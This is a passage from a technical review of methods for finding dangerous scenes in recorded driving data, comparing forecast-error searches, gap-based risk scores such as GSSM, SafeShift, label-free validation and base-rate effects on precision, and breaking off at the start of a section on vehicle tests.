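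Direct measurements of forecast error in risky traffic have given conflicting results. *AMD* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) and *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) each present a predictor meant to do better on rare movements and test it on the nuScenes recordings of urban driving. The table gives the average error in metres at the end of a six-second forecast.

| Group | *AMD* | *SAIL* |
|---|---|---|
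| Riskiest 1%, by time-to-collision (TTC) | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Abrupt braking | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Abrupt lane changes | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Normal movement | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The earlier predictor did slightly better on the riskiest 1% than on average, while the later one did 70% worse. In the later results, though, the error was higher for the riskiest 2% (1.70 metres) than for the riskiest 1%. *SAIL* suggests that the top 1% may include predictable hazards such as steady close following.

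The way *SAIL* measures risk may be part of the problem. It divides the speed at which two road users approach each other by the distance between their centres, without checking whether their paths cross. Suppose two cars pass in opposite directions, 3.5 metres apart sideways, with a combined speed of 30 m/s. Shortly before they pass, the result corresponds to a time to collision (TTC) of 0.23 seconds, although neither driver is in danger. If the "riskiest" group contains many such cars, we can learn little about real conflicts from its forecast errors.

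The results for manoeuvres are clearer. Final errors were 38% higher for abrupt braking than for normal movement and 81% higher for abrupt lane changes. However, the two papers report identical errors for every type of manoeuvre at four and six seconds, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that distance errors identify risky scenes. It ranked about 170,000 recorded scenarios from a public Waymo dataset by a danger score, trained predictors on the lower 80% and tested them on the top 20%. The better predictor's average position error barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.74 metres, but the average number of other road users hit per forecast path rose from 0.044 to 0.100. In crowded scenes, an error of less than a metre can determine whether a forecast path hits a cyclist.

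All these studies measure error using only the best of several forecasts. If one of 25 forecast paths includes sudden braking, the error is small when the driver brakes, even if the predictor gave that path a very low probability. A single forecast, like the one Lyu and colleagues used in Los Angeles, would probably have a larger error. The evidence therefore supports the first premise for dangers that begin with an abrupt manoeuvre, but not for closeness or low TTC in general.

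### Are badly forecast scenes dangerous?

Most of the scenes that a predictor forecasts worst can't be dangerous, because dangerous scenes are too rare. At the 100-Car study's rate of crashes and near-crashes, about one five-second scene in 40,000 is critical. Even if the worst-forecast 1% included every critical scene, about 399 of every 400 scenes in it would not be critical.

The usual reply is that a flagged scene is only a candidate for review. Watching 400 scenes at 30 seconds each takes 3.3 hours, compared with 56 hours to play the whole recording at normal speed. The method therefore needs only a weaker premise, that badly forecast scenes contain a much higher share of critical events than the rest. The freeway test supports a similar claim, although for low TTC instead of confirmed near-crashes. But the 100-Car reviewers also needed roughly 3.3 hours per event, using simple triggers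 for hard braking and swerving. Even a very good search by forecast error has to do better than such triggers or find events that they miss.

Reviewers also can't recover scenarios that the search missed. Even if they discard every U-turn, the results still won't include tailgating, so several researchers have tried to score danger more directly.

### Comparing gaps instead of forecasts

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) introduces the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), which is also learned from normal driving but rises only when road users get unusually close. It compares the gap between two road users with the gaps people normally leave in the same context, such as at the same speeds and angle of approach.

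One threshold doesn't suit every context. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, point out that a TTC of three seconds could be dangerous on a highway but ordinary for a car slowing down at an urban intersection.

GSSM rests on two assumptions:

- potential collisions come before real ones and develop out of interactions that were safe until then;
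- in the same context, a smaller gap always means a higher risk of collision.

The first assumption lets the researchers extrapolate from normal driving to crashes. The second gives the score a direction, so GSSM treats an unusually large gap as safe, while an Isolation Forest can flag it.

Let $s$ be the gap and $X$ the context, and let $\Pr(S > s \mid X)$ be the share of gaps in that context that are larger than $s$. If we observe $n$ other gaps in the same context, the chance that $s$ is smaller than all of them is $\Pr(S > s \mid X)^n$. GSSM finds the $n$ for which this chance is one half and takes its logarithm:

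$$\text{GSSM}(s, X) = \log_{10}\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \Pr(S > s \mid X)}\right]$$

If 1 in 1,000 gaps in that context is smaller, $\Pr(S > s \mid X)$ is 0.999, so $n$ is $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.999 \approx 693$ and the score is about 2.84. If only 1 in 10,000 is smaller, the score is about 3.84. The median gap scores 0, and larger gaps have negative scores.

No dataset contains thousands of examples of exactly the same context, so a neural network estimates the distribution of gaps from similar contexts. For each context, the network predicts the centre and width of a bell curve for the logarithm of the gap, which means the gap itself has a lognormal distribution. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded gaps as probable as possible under these curves. It also penalises the network for giving very different curves to nearly identical contexts.

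Suppose the median gap on an open road is 20 metres and the standard deviation of the log gap is 0.5. A 10-metre gap then scores 0.9, and a 5-metre gap scores 2.4. In a traffic jam with a median gap of 6 metres and the same standard deviation, a 5-metre gap scores only 0.2.

This helps with both mistakes in the first table. Steady tailgating gets a high score for as long as it lasts, even if it is easy to forecast. A U-turn on an empty road gets no score because there is no other road user to measure a gap to.

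GSSM still learns what is common. If most drivers on a fast, busy freeway stay ten metres behind the car ahead, that gap is about the median and scores around 0. The highest scores also depend on the assumed shape of the curve, because a score of 4 means that about 1 gap in 14,000 is smaller, and the training data will rarely include that many examples of a similar context.

### GSSM on recorded crashes and near-crashes

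Jiao and colleagues trained their basic version on lane changes from German highways and tested it on crashes and near-crashes from the American SHRP 2 study. The training data had no risk labels. The SHRP 2 recordings don't include the vehicles' positions, so the researchers reconstructed their paths from each car's own signals and its forward radar. The final test covered 110 crashes, 2,481 near-crashes and 3,777 safe periods.

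They compared GSSM with four measures that work in two dimensions:

- two-dimensional TTC takes the smaller of the TTC along the road and the TTC across it;
- Anticipated Collision Time divides the shortest distance between two road users by the speed at which it is shrinking;
- Time Advantage is the expected time between two road users passing the same spot;
- the Emergency Index measures how strongly someone would have to act to avoid a collision.

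Like average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking. Random scoring would give an area of about 0.41 in this test, because 41% of the examples were dangerous. The last column gives the median warning time before contact in a crash or the closest approach in a near-crash.

| Measure | Area under the curve | Precision when catching at least 80% of events | Precision when catching at least 90% | Median warning |
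|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.900 | 88.7% | 81.4% | 2.60 s |
| Emergency Index | 0.842 | 70.6% | 53.9% | 2.26 s |
| Anticipated Collision Time | 0.824 | 85.0% | 79.5% | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.818 | 86.5% | 67.4% | 2.83 s |
| Time Advantage | 0.700 | 73.8% | 64.0% | 1.73 s |

GSSM was the most accurate overall, even though its training data was collected in another country with different equipment. But its precision was only two to four percentage points higher than that of Anticipated Collision Time, and two of the older measures gave slightly earlier warnings. Each measure's warning time covers only the events it detected.

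The detailed results for GSSM are more mixed than the abstract's claim that it consistently outperformed the older measures across types of interaction. In rear-end conflicts, which made up 69% of the events, a version of GSSM that also used weather and recent movements had an area of 0.858, compared with 0.911 for the Emergency Index. GSSM had the best precision in these conflicts when each measure had to catch at least 90% of the events. It had a clearer advantage in conflicts with cars in adjacent lanes, where its area was 0.771 and the next best was 0.698. The test included only 31 conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, so it provides little evidence about them.

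The researchers' choice of events may also have made the test easier. SHRP 2 labels don't record which nearby road user was the source of danger, so the researchers decided this by a vote among the measures under test. At least eight of these measures were versions of GSSM, and four were older measures. The researchers kept an event only if one road user received more than a third of the votes and less than a third went against it. This removed nearly half of the 4,875 events they had prepared. An event could not pass the vote if none of the measures detected rising danger, so the results overstate how many dangers these measures would catch in unfiltered recordings. The test also excludes conflicts with vehicles behind, because the radar faces forward. Only 110 of the 1,942 crashes in the original data reached the final test.

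False alarms would be a problem in ordinary driving. When GSSM caught 80% of the events, it also flagged about 7% of the safe periods. Jiao and colleagues had already removed periods in which the other road user braked harder than 1.5 m/s², so the rate in ordinary traffic could be higher. Users also need some labelled events to choose a threshold. For one version, the researchers chose 2.52 because it gave the best precision among thresholds that caught at least 85% of events. About 1 gap in 480 is smaller than a gap with that score.

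GSSM ignores how severe a collision would be, and there is no guarantee of how it will respond to sensor noise. More training data didn't always help. Adding German lane changes to a version trained on ordinary SHRP 2 driving steadily improved its results on sideways conflicts, but as recordings from urban intersections were added, its results on crossing conflicts improved at first and then got worse.

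### What would have happened otherwise

GSSM scores the gaps that people left, so it can miss dangers that a driver avoided early. Suppose a driver sees a child running towards the kerb and slows down well before the crossing. The car never gets close to the child, so the recording looks uneventful. *SafeShift* tries to find such scenes by calculating what would have happened if the driver hadn't reacted.

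For each road user, Stoler and colleagues work out which lane it is following and extend its path along that lane at constant speed, as if the driver were distracted. A pedestrian or anyone else without a lane continues in a straight line. They then score the road user twice, once for the recorded path and once for the passive path. Everybody else moves as recorded in both cases. The final score is the higher of the two:

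$$\text{score}_i = \max\left(\text{score}_i^{\text{recorded}},\ \text{score}_i^{\text{passive}}\right)$$

Each score combines measures of one road user's movement, such as speed and acceleration, with measures for pairs of road users, such as TTC, time headway and direct collisions. *SafeShift* takes the most dangerous value of each measure during the scenario, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds the results. To score a whole scenario, it adds up the road users' scores, giving less weight to road users far from those a predictor has to forecast, and adjusts for the number of road users.

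The passive path is a simple forecast, so a difference between it and the recorded path is a kind of forecast error. But *SafeShift* scores the danger along each path rather than the distance between them. A U-turn on an empty road scores low because there is little danger on either path, even though the paths differ greatly. Braking for the child changes the path only modestly, but it scores high because the passive path leads to a collision.

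Drivers easily avoid many potential collisions in ordinary driving. A driver travelling at 20 m/s, 100 metres from a stationary queue, would hit it in five seconds without braking. Stopping in time takes only about 2 m/s² of braking, which is routine at busy traffic lights. The passive path also leaves out other people's reactions, although a pedestrian might jump back or another driver might brake. A high score therefore indicates that a scene required attention, as much routine driving does.

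The experiment is only weak evidence that the passive path helps. When Stoler and colleagues scored scenarios by recorded behaviour alone and held out the top 20%, forecast trajectories collided with 0.088 other road users on average. Including the passive path raised this to 0.100. But the score already gives extra weight to road users who are close together, and forecast trajectories are more likely to collide with something in crowded scenes. The researchers didn't report whether people considered the high-scoring scenarios dangerous.

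*RCG* later used the difference between the two scores to label behaviour. If the recorded path scored well below the passive one, the road user had made the situation safer; if it scored well above, less safe; and anything in between counted as neutral. This is a sensible way to separate the driver who causes a problem from the one who solves it. However, *RCG* set the cut-offs to make the three groups about the same size, so roughly a third of everyday behaviour counted as "unsafe".

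### Combining surprise with risk

Forecast error and closeness miss different dangers, so it makes sense to use both. *SAIL* calculates three numbers for each recorded path: the final error of an existing predictor, the highest inverse TTC, and a measure of how sharply the vehicle turned or changed its acceleration. Rao and colleagues use these numbers to train a better predictor. A review team could instead use them to rank scenes, but would have to decide how to combine them.

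The table shows two ways of doing this, with invented values from 0 to 1 for the scenes in the first table.

| Scene | Surprise | Risk | Product | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in traffic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Steady tailgating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| U-turn on an empty road | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Lane-keeping in light traffic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

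Multiplying removes the U-turn from the top of the list but leaves the tailgating near the bottom. Taking the larger value moves the tailgating up but keeps the U-turn at the top. Multiplying is therefore better when reviewers have little time, and taking the larger value is better when missing a danger would have serious consequences.

Ranking by risk alone would order all four scenes sensibly, but only because the invented risk values are correct. Real risk measures miss some conflicts. For example, ordinary time-to-collision (TTC) stays infinite when two cars drift sideways into each other. Surprise is most useful where the risk measure fails. One practical option is to keep two lists, one ranked by risk and one by surprise, and review the top of each to see which score finds real conflicts.

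*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each vehicle by multiplying perceived risk by physical cost, and uses a predictor to estimate the result. Perceived risk comes from a zone ahead of the car where a driver would feel threatened. This zone gets longer with speed and wider with distance and steering angle. Physical cost rises with the other vehicle's speed and with the speed difference between the vehicles, and falls with distance.

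Xiong and colleagues trained a network to forecast this score and the vehicles' movements together, using only what had happened so far. The score doesn't include forecast error. They argue that predictors trained to minimise average error produce smooth, typical futures that can hide an approaching collision. This is a serious weakness for their purpose, because their network scores a scene before the outcome is known. A search by forecast error is done after the outcome is known, and an overly smooth forecast makes sudden braking easier to find.

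On FLUID, a collection of recordings from urban intersections with risk labels, a risky example scored higher than a safe one 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a random score. The network had trained on different locations, so this tests whether it works in new places. But about a quarter of vehicles at these intersections were involved in potential conflicts, far more than in ordinary driving. The network was also trained to match a formula with hand-chosen settings, so it may have learned the formula's errors.

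### Scores and real collisions

Li and colleagues, who train models to score driving risk, criticize this work more broadly, arguing that neither GSSM nor the forecast errors of Lyu and colleagues are calibrated to collisions. With a calibrated score, situations that score the same would lead to a crash about equally often, and we would know how often. A rise in GSSM from 3 to 4 means the gap is ten times rarer in its context, not that a crash is ten times more likely. Forecast errors have no fixed relationship with crash probability either.

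Full calibration would require far more crashes than any naturalistic study has recorded. Li and colleagues therefore aim only to put situations in the right order. They train on pairs in which one moment should be riskier than the other:

- two moments from the same crash or near-crash, where the later one should be riskier;
- a moment from a crash or near-crash and one from normal driving;
- a recorded moment and an altered copy with, for example, a smaller gap or a higher closing speed.

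If the model gives moments $a$ and $b$ the scores $R(a)$ and $R(b)$, the probability that $a$ is riskier is

$$P(a \text{ riskier than } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

With scores of 3 and 1, this probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the expected orders more probable, and ties the scores of moments around impact to a fixed high value. The method needs labels only for whole events, and one event can provide many pairs. The researchers used 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, with about 10,000 pairs in each training run.

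The model was tested on other 100-Car sequences and on SHRP 2 crashes, which it hadn't trained on. The warning times are averages at a threshold that gives at least 90% precision.

| Score | Precision when catching at least 90% of events, 100-Car | The same, SHRP 2 crashes | Average warning, SHRP 2 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65.4% | 0% | 1.83 s |
| Time Advantage | 98.1% | 75.6% | 0.75 s |
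| Emergency Index | 97.3% | 70.2% | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 97.2% | 93.7% | 2.63 s |
| Trained on comparisons | 99.4% | 93.7% | 5.96 s |

The 0% for TTC presumably means no threshold caught 90% of the crashes. GSSM did no better than two of the older measures on the 100-Car data but far better on the SHRP 2 crashes. These results are encouraging support from a separate team, although both teams used the same reconstructed SHRP 2 paths.

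The model trained on comparisons matched GSSM's precision on those crashes and warned more than three seconds earlier. The dangerous sequences begin at the labelled start of the event or 4.5 seconds before impact, whichever is earlier. The model's average warning time of almost six seconds therefore suggests that it often gave the alarm near the beginning of a sequence. It may have recognised danger early, or it may have learned other differences between the dangerous recordings and the safe ones, from which the researchers had removed hard braking. In one 100-Car crash, the score fell while the speed difference temporarily shrank, then rose again before impact, so the model hadn't simply learned to raise the score steadily as impact approached.

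Li and colleagues also used comparisons to adjust GSSM itself, but this improved its results only slightly. On the 100-Car data, its average warning time rose from 3.49 to 3.54 seconds. Combining GSSM with the Emergency Index helped much more, and the combined score reached 100% precision while catching at least 90% of the events. With so few sequences, the 100% figure is uncertain, but it suggests that a rare gap and the need for strong evasive action are complementary signs of danger. A team with even a few hundred labelled events could therefore use them to learn how much weight to give each score.

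## Judging a detector without a complete set of labels

Researchers also need labelled events to tell whether a detector works. In supervised learning, they hold back some labelled examples and count how many the model gets right. *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models* (2024) explains that this check is impossible without labels, and that surprisingly little research has looked for a replacement. Teams searching driving data have mostly relied on evidence that the detector's ranking is stable, that the ranking agrees with a simpler measure of danger, that the detector picks out staged or simulated anomalies, or that it picks out recorded crashes.

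### Stable rankings

A ranking is stable if it barely changes when someone alters the detector's settings or random seed. Instability is a warning sign because the scenes a reviewer watches would then depend on chance. But a stable ranking can still be useless. Ranking scenes by the number of vehicles in them, for example, gives the same order every time. Lyu and colleagues found near-perfect stability in Los Angeles, but this is even weaker evidence that a ranking is useful, because the setting they varied can't change the order.

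Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested whether such checks can identify a good detector. They ran 297 models, built from eight algorithms with different settings, on 39 data sets. They then used seven label-free strategies to pick a model for each data set, with the true labels used only to score the results. One strategy tested stability by picking the model that agreed best with other versions of the same algorithm. Three others used agreement across all the models.

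Average precision was 0.34 for a model picked at random and about 0.38 for one picked for stability. Models picked for agreement across the pool reached 0.37 to 0.40. But an Isolation Forest with random settings also reached 0.40, and it doesn't require training 297 models first. The other three strategies, which judged each model by itself, did no better than random choice. Stability and agreement therefore carry some information, but not enough to be useful in practice. Ma and colleagues also doubt the idea behind the stability test, because most detectors, including good ones, are sensitive to their settings.

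*Towards Unsupervised Validation* is more optimistic, reporting that a group of detectors chosen partly for their agreement does better than the average detector and practically removes the need to choose a single one. Ma and colleagues' agreement strategies also beat the average, so the two studies don't really conflict. Agreement is least helpful when detectors share a weakness. For example, tracking errors can distort the results of searches by both forecast error and time-to-collision (TTC).

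### The dilemma of proxies

A proxy is a rule or measure used in place of true labels, such as a TTC below 1.5 seconds. A detector that flags exactly the same scenes as the proxy isn't worth using, because the proxy is easier to compute. If the detector flags different scenes, it may have found dangers that the proxy misses, or it may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the proxy alone.

Two results discussed above illustrate both sides of the dilemma. Le and colleagues found that 84 of their 100 top-ranked windows matched hand-written rules, which shows at best that their detector could replace those rules. Lyu and colleagues' 388 extra scenes could be discoveries or mistakes.

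*Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) presents Deep-Flow, a detector trained on 250,000 scenarios from a public Waymo data set. Deep-Flow estimates how probable a vehicle's path was, given the map, the surrounding traffic and the lane where the vehicle ended up. The 8,856 test scenarios had no labels, so Guillen-Perez counted a scenario as critical if a vehicle braked harder than 5 m/s² or turned faster than 1.5 radians (86 degrees) per second.

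Deep-Flow scored 0.766 on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen critical scenario gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule that looked only for hard braking scored 0.682, and Guillen-Perez concludes that Deep-Flow gives a more reliable signal. But hard braking is half of the definition of "critical". If the rule used the same threshold, it made no false alarms, and its AUROC depends only on the share $R$ of critical scenarios that it caught:

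$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + R}{2}$$

A score of 0.682 then means that about 36% of the critical scenarios involved hard braking. Adding the rule about turning would raise the score to a perfect 1. The comparison therefore can't show that Deep-Flow is better than simple rules.

The turning rule may also have selected tracking errors. A car travelling at 10 m/s and turning at 1.5 radians per second needs a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s², nearly twice what tyres can usually provide on a dry road. Unless a selected vehicle was skidding or moving slowly, its recorded direction was probably wrong.

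Deep-Flow seems mainly to separate simple driving from complex driving. Ordinary scenarios formed two groups, with log-likelihoods of around 165 for simple manoeuvres and 55 for complex urban traffic. Critical scenarios clustered around 50, close to the complex group, and none scored above 130. A team could use the scores to discard the simplest driving, but would still have to find the critical scenarios among the complex ones.

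Guillen-Perez considers the scenarios that the rules missed to be the most valuable result, including illegal U-turns, cars crossing double yellow lines and aggressive cut-ins. Disagreement with the rules therefore counts in the detector's favour, as agreement does. These finds are plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many high-scoring scenarios turned out to be harmless.

A reviewer can compare two methods by labeling only the scenes that one flagged and the other didn't. In Los Angeles, the residual method and the Isolation Forest that used no forecasts had 2,225 flagged scenes in common. Those scenes can't affect which list has more dangerous ones, so the reviewer would need to compare only the other 607 flagged by the residual method and the other 610 flagged by the Isolation Forest. Watching a random hundred from each group, at 30 seconds per scene, would take less than two hours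 and reveal any large difference.

### Staged and simulated anomalies

Researchers can add anomalies to real driving data and then check a detector against a complete record of what they changed. *TrajMind* (2026) adds slowdowns and bunching to real trips in three cities because no known public data set has real labels for anomalies involving groups of vehicles. *CroTad* (2025) adds detours and route switches to taxi and bus tracks because labelling by hand costs too much. But these tests cover only anomalies that somebody thought of, and a detector may respond to signs of editing instead of unusual driving.

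Artificial anomalies can help teams choose a detector if the anomalies are subtle enough. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, using photographs of birds, flowers and industrial products. They made anomalies by pasting part of a picture elsewhere in the same picture, or by blending two normal pictures with an image generator. Tests on these pictures identified the best of ten models in seven of eight cases. Pictures from an unrelated collection didn't work as anomalies because they were so different that detectors found them too easily. Similarly, almost any detector would do well on a driving test full of wild swerves.

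Most benchmarks for anomalies that unfold over time feature unusual objects and often leave out unusual vehicle behaviour, according to *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). R-U-MAAD is an exception. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues built it by adding simulated driving to real traffic (*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, 2022). Detectors train without labels on 205,942 recorded sequences from Argoverse, a public collection of urban driving, with another 39,472 for validation.

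To make the test set, the researchers replayed some validation scenes in a simulator and had a person steer one vehicle with a keyboard. Everyone else moved as recorded and so couldn't react to the steered vehicle. The researchers justify this by assuming that the abnormal driving happens too suddenly for others to respond. They recorded 80 abnormal sequences and 80 normal ones. A person steered a vehicle in the normal sequences too, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising simulated driving.

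The 13 kinds of abnormal driving are:

- driving against the traffic, leaving the road, entering the wrong lane and staggering;
- cancelling a turn halfway and turning at the last minute;
- tailgating, obstructing the vehicle behind and pushing another vehicle aside;
- swerving and aggressive cutting across, each to the left and to the right.

Human annotators labelled each tenth of a second of driving. They marked 1,412 time steps as abnormal, 5,695 as normal and 438 as too unclear to count. The abnormal driving lasts under two and a half minutes in total, including seven seconds of tailgating.

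The researchers compared 11 methods. Two approximate the vehicle's path with a straight line. Three score the path by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The other six score an autoencoder's compressed version of the path, either against the boundary of a one-class support vector machine or by its distance from a central point. All the figures are percentages.

| Method | Uses neighbouring vehicles | Uses the map | Area under the precision–recall curve | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
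|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | No | 47.19 | 72.30 | 81.20 |
| Line from first to last position | No | No | 50.45 | 73.14 | 82.22 |
| Autoencoder | No | No | 59.21 | 76.56 | 77.62 |
| Autoencoder | Yes | No | 59.65 | 76.75 | 76.48 |
| Autoencoder | Yes | Yes | 57.19 | 75.25 | 75.94 |
| Boundary | No | No | 34.47 | 50.47 | 98.33 |
| Boundary | Yes | No | 33.32 | 59.16 | 91.27 |
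| Boundary | Yes | Yes | 51.88 | 72.94 | 82.02 |
| Distance from centre | No | No | 51.37 | 69.34 | 88.79 |
| Distance from centre | Yes | No | 48.09 | 69.65 | 85.44 |
| Distance from centre | Yes | Yes | 53.14 | 72.33 | 85.55 |

Random scores would give an area under the precision–recall curve of about 20%, because a fifth of the counted time steps are abnormal. The best method reached 59.65%. A straight line, which needed no training, reached 50.45%, about three-quarters of the best method's improvement over chance. The boundary methods did badly even though the researchers tuned them on a fifth of the labelled test data.

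Information about neighbouring vehicles raised the autoencoder's result by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be chance with so few sequences. This is surprising, because more than half of the abnormal time steps involve driving that is abnormal in relation to other vehicles, such as tailgating. One likely reason is that an autoencoder receives the path it has to rebuild, so it can rebuild it fairly well without information about other vehicles.

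No later results on R-U-MAAD seem to have appeared, but some have for MAAD, the same group's earlier dataset of simulated highway driving with two cars. The best method in Wiederer and colleagues' original test had an area of 55.2%, against 54.5% for constant velocity. *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (Chakraborty, Ji and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 69.0% with a model that forecasts each car's next position and is also given the positions of the lanes that car may legally enter. The largest improvement was on wrong-way driving, where AUROC rose from 73% to almost 100%.

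In Chakraborty and colleagues' other experiments, a simple network had an area of 43.5% when it forecast the next position, compared with 16.9% for a similar network that reconstructed the path. Constant velocity still did better than either, and two of the forecasting network's ten training runs did worse than chance. Adding the other car's position without the lanes lowered the result to 14.8%. The researchers chose their settings on a fifth of the labelled test data but reported results on the whole test set, so the 69.0% may be slightly too high.

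### Recorded crashes

A test on recorded crashes can show that a detector responds to real danger. *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection* (2023) tests its detector frame by frame on accident videos and reports results separately for each type of accident. Separate results can reveal, for example, that a detector finds rear-end collisions but misses collisions with pedestrians.

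However, a test on known crashes can include only events that have already been found. Jiao and colleagues' test on SHRP 2 recordings, for example, was limited to events identified by triggers, drivers or reviewers, so it couldn't measure how well a detector finds near misses that all of them missed. Dangerous events are also far more common in crash collections than in ordinary traffic, so good results on these collections don't show how many false alarms a reviewer would face in practice.

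### Precision when danger is rare

R-U-MAAD contains far too much abnormal driving as well, but its false alarm rates make it possible to calculate what would happen if danger were rarer. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false alarm rate, meaning the share of normal cases that the detector flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

At 95% recall, the lowest false alarm rate on the benchmark was 75.94%. With a base rate of 20%, precision is

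$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.7594} \approx 24\%$$

Flagging at random would give a precision of 20%. If only one case in 1,000 is abnormal, the detector's precision falls to 0.125%, or one correct flag in 800. The reviewer would have to watch about three-quarters of the recording and would still miss 5% of the abnormal cases.

The table shows how much lower the false alarm rate would need to be. Recall is 95% throughout, and the last column uses the 100-Car study's rate of crashes and near-crashes per five-second scene.

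| False alarm rate | Precision at a base rate of 20% | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.94% | 24% | 0.125% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 96% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 49% | 2% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Such software needs to catch most break-ins, but Axelsson argued that its false alarm rate is what limits its usefulness.

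The benchmark's 95% target is stricter than a review team needs. In the first tenth of a second of a swerve, most of the 1.6-second window the detector examines is still normal driving, so that time step is hard to flag. A reviewer can find the swerve from a single flag anywhere in it. The team may also accept lower recall in return for fewer false alarms.

Counting larger units, such as scenes instead of vehicles, can also improve a detector's scores. *Detecting Socially Abnormal Highway Driving Behaviors via Recurrent Graph Attention Networks* (2023) found that every method it tested was much better at detecting abnormal scenes than abnormal vehicles. It attributes this partly to abnormal cases making up a larger share of scenes than of vehicles. Results for vehicles, time steps and scenes therefore aren't comparable.

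AUROC does not reflect the base rate, because it depends on recall, which uses only abnormal cases, and the false alarm rate, which uses only normal ones. If every normal time step in R-U-MAAD were copied 250 times, about one time step in 1,000 would be abnormal. The AUROC of the autoencoder that uses the map would stay at 75.25%, but its precision at 95% recall would fall from 24% to about 0.12%.

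Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend using precision and recall when one class is much larger than the other. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common view that the area under the precision–recall curve is generally better than the area under the ROC curve for comparing models on such data. They show that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. A driving detector could raise its score by improving on congested freeways, where conflicts are frequent, while remaining poor at pedestrian crossings. The area under the precision–recall curve also changes with the base rate, so a detector that scores 60% on one data set may be worse than one that scores 30% on another. For a team with time to watch 500 scenes,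 precision among the top 500 is more useful than the area under either curve, preferably with separate figures for each kind of road.

### Reviewing a sample

A team can measure precision on its own recordings with a modest amount of labelling. It should first finalize the detector's settings and cut-off, and merge overlapping scenes so that each event counts once. It then draws random samples of flagged and unflagged scenes, shuffles them and hides the scores, because reviewers who know that a scene was flagged may look harder for something wrong with it. Two people should judge each scene from video, using the same written definition of danger, and a third can settle disagreements.

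Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 scenes. Each reviewer watches 400 flagged scenes and 600 unflagged ones, which takes just over eight hours at 30 seconds per scene. If 20 of the 400 flagged scenes are dangerous, precision is about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. All 1,000 flagged scenes should then include about 50 dangerous ones.

Estimating what the detector missed is much harder. Suppose none of the 600 unflagged scenes is dangerous. If a share $q$ of all unflagged scenes were dangerous, the chance of drawing none would be

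$$(1-q)^{600} \approx e^{-600q}$$

This falls below 5% only when $q$ is above $3/600$, or 0.5%. The sample therefore can't rule out 495 dangerous scenes among the 99,000 that the detector didn't flag. The detector's recall could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%. To show that it missed no more than 50, reviewers would have to watch nearly 6,000 unflagged scenes and find none dangerous, which would take each reviewer about 50 hours.

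Reviewers can find missed events with less viewing if they start where those events are most likely, such as scenes just below the cut-off or with unusually small gaps. Suppose 2,000 unflagged scenes have such gaps, and 6 of 300 sampled at random are dangerous. The detector then missed about 40 dangerous scenes in this group alone, so its recall is probably no higher than $50/(50+40)$, or 56%. Reviewers should still watch some of the remaining 97,000 scenes, because some dangerous scenes may have neither large forecast errors nor small gaps.

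A second search method allows a rough estimate of the total. If one method finds $n_1$ dangerous scenes, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the total is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With 50 scenes on one list, 40 on the other and 20 on both, the estimated total is 100. This assumes that a scene found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. Forecast errors and braking triggers both find hard braking easily, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Pairing forecast errors with moments when drivers pressed an alarm button would probably work better, although drivers also tend to notice sudden events.

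The team can also mix known near-crashes into the recordings and count how many the detector flags. Ideally, the added near-crashes were recorded with the same kind of sensors as the rest, because otherwise the detector may respond to differences in the equipment. The result applies only to the kinds of near-crash the team added, but the test takes no extra viewing time.

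## From flagged scenes to vehicle tests

A confirmed near-crash shows only what a human driver did. To turn it into a test of an autonomous vehicle, engineers have to rebuild the situation and let the vehicle's software drive. For example, a search might flag a scene in which a van travelling at 17 m/s moves into a lane 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. The car's driver brakes half a second later and just avoids a collision.

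### One scene, step by step

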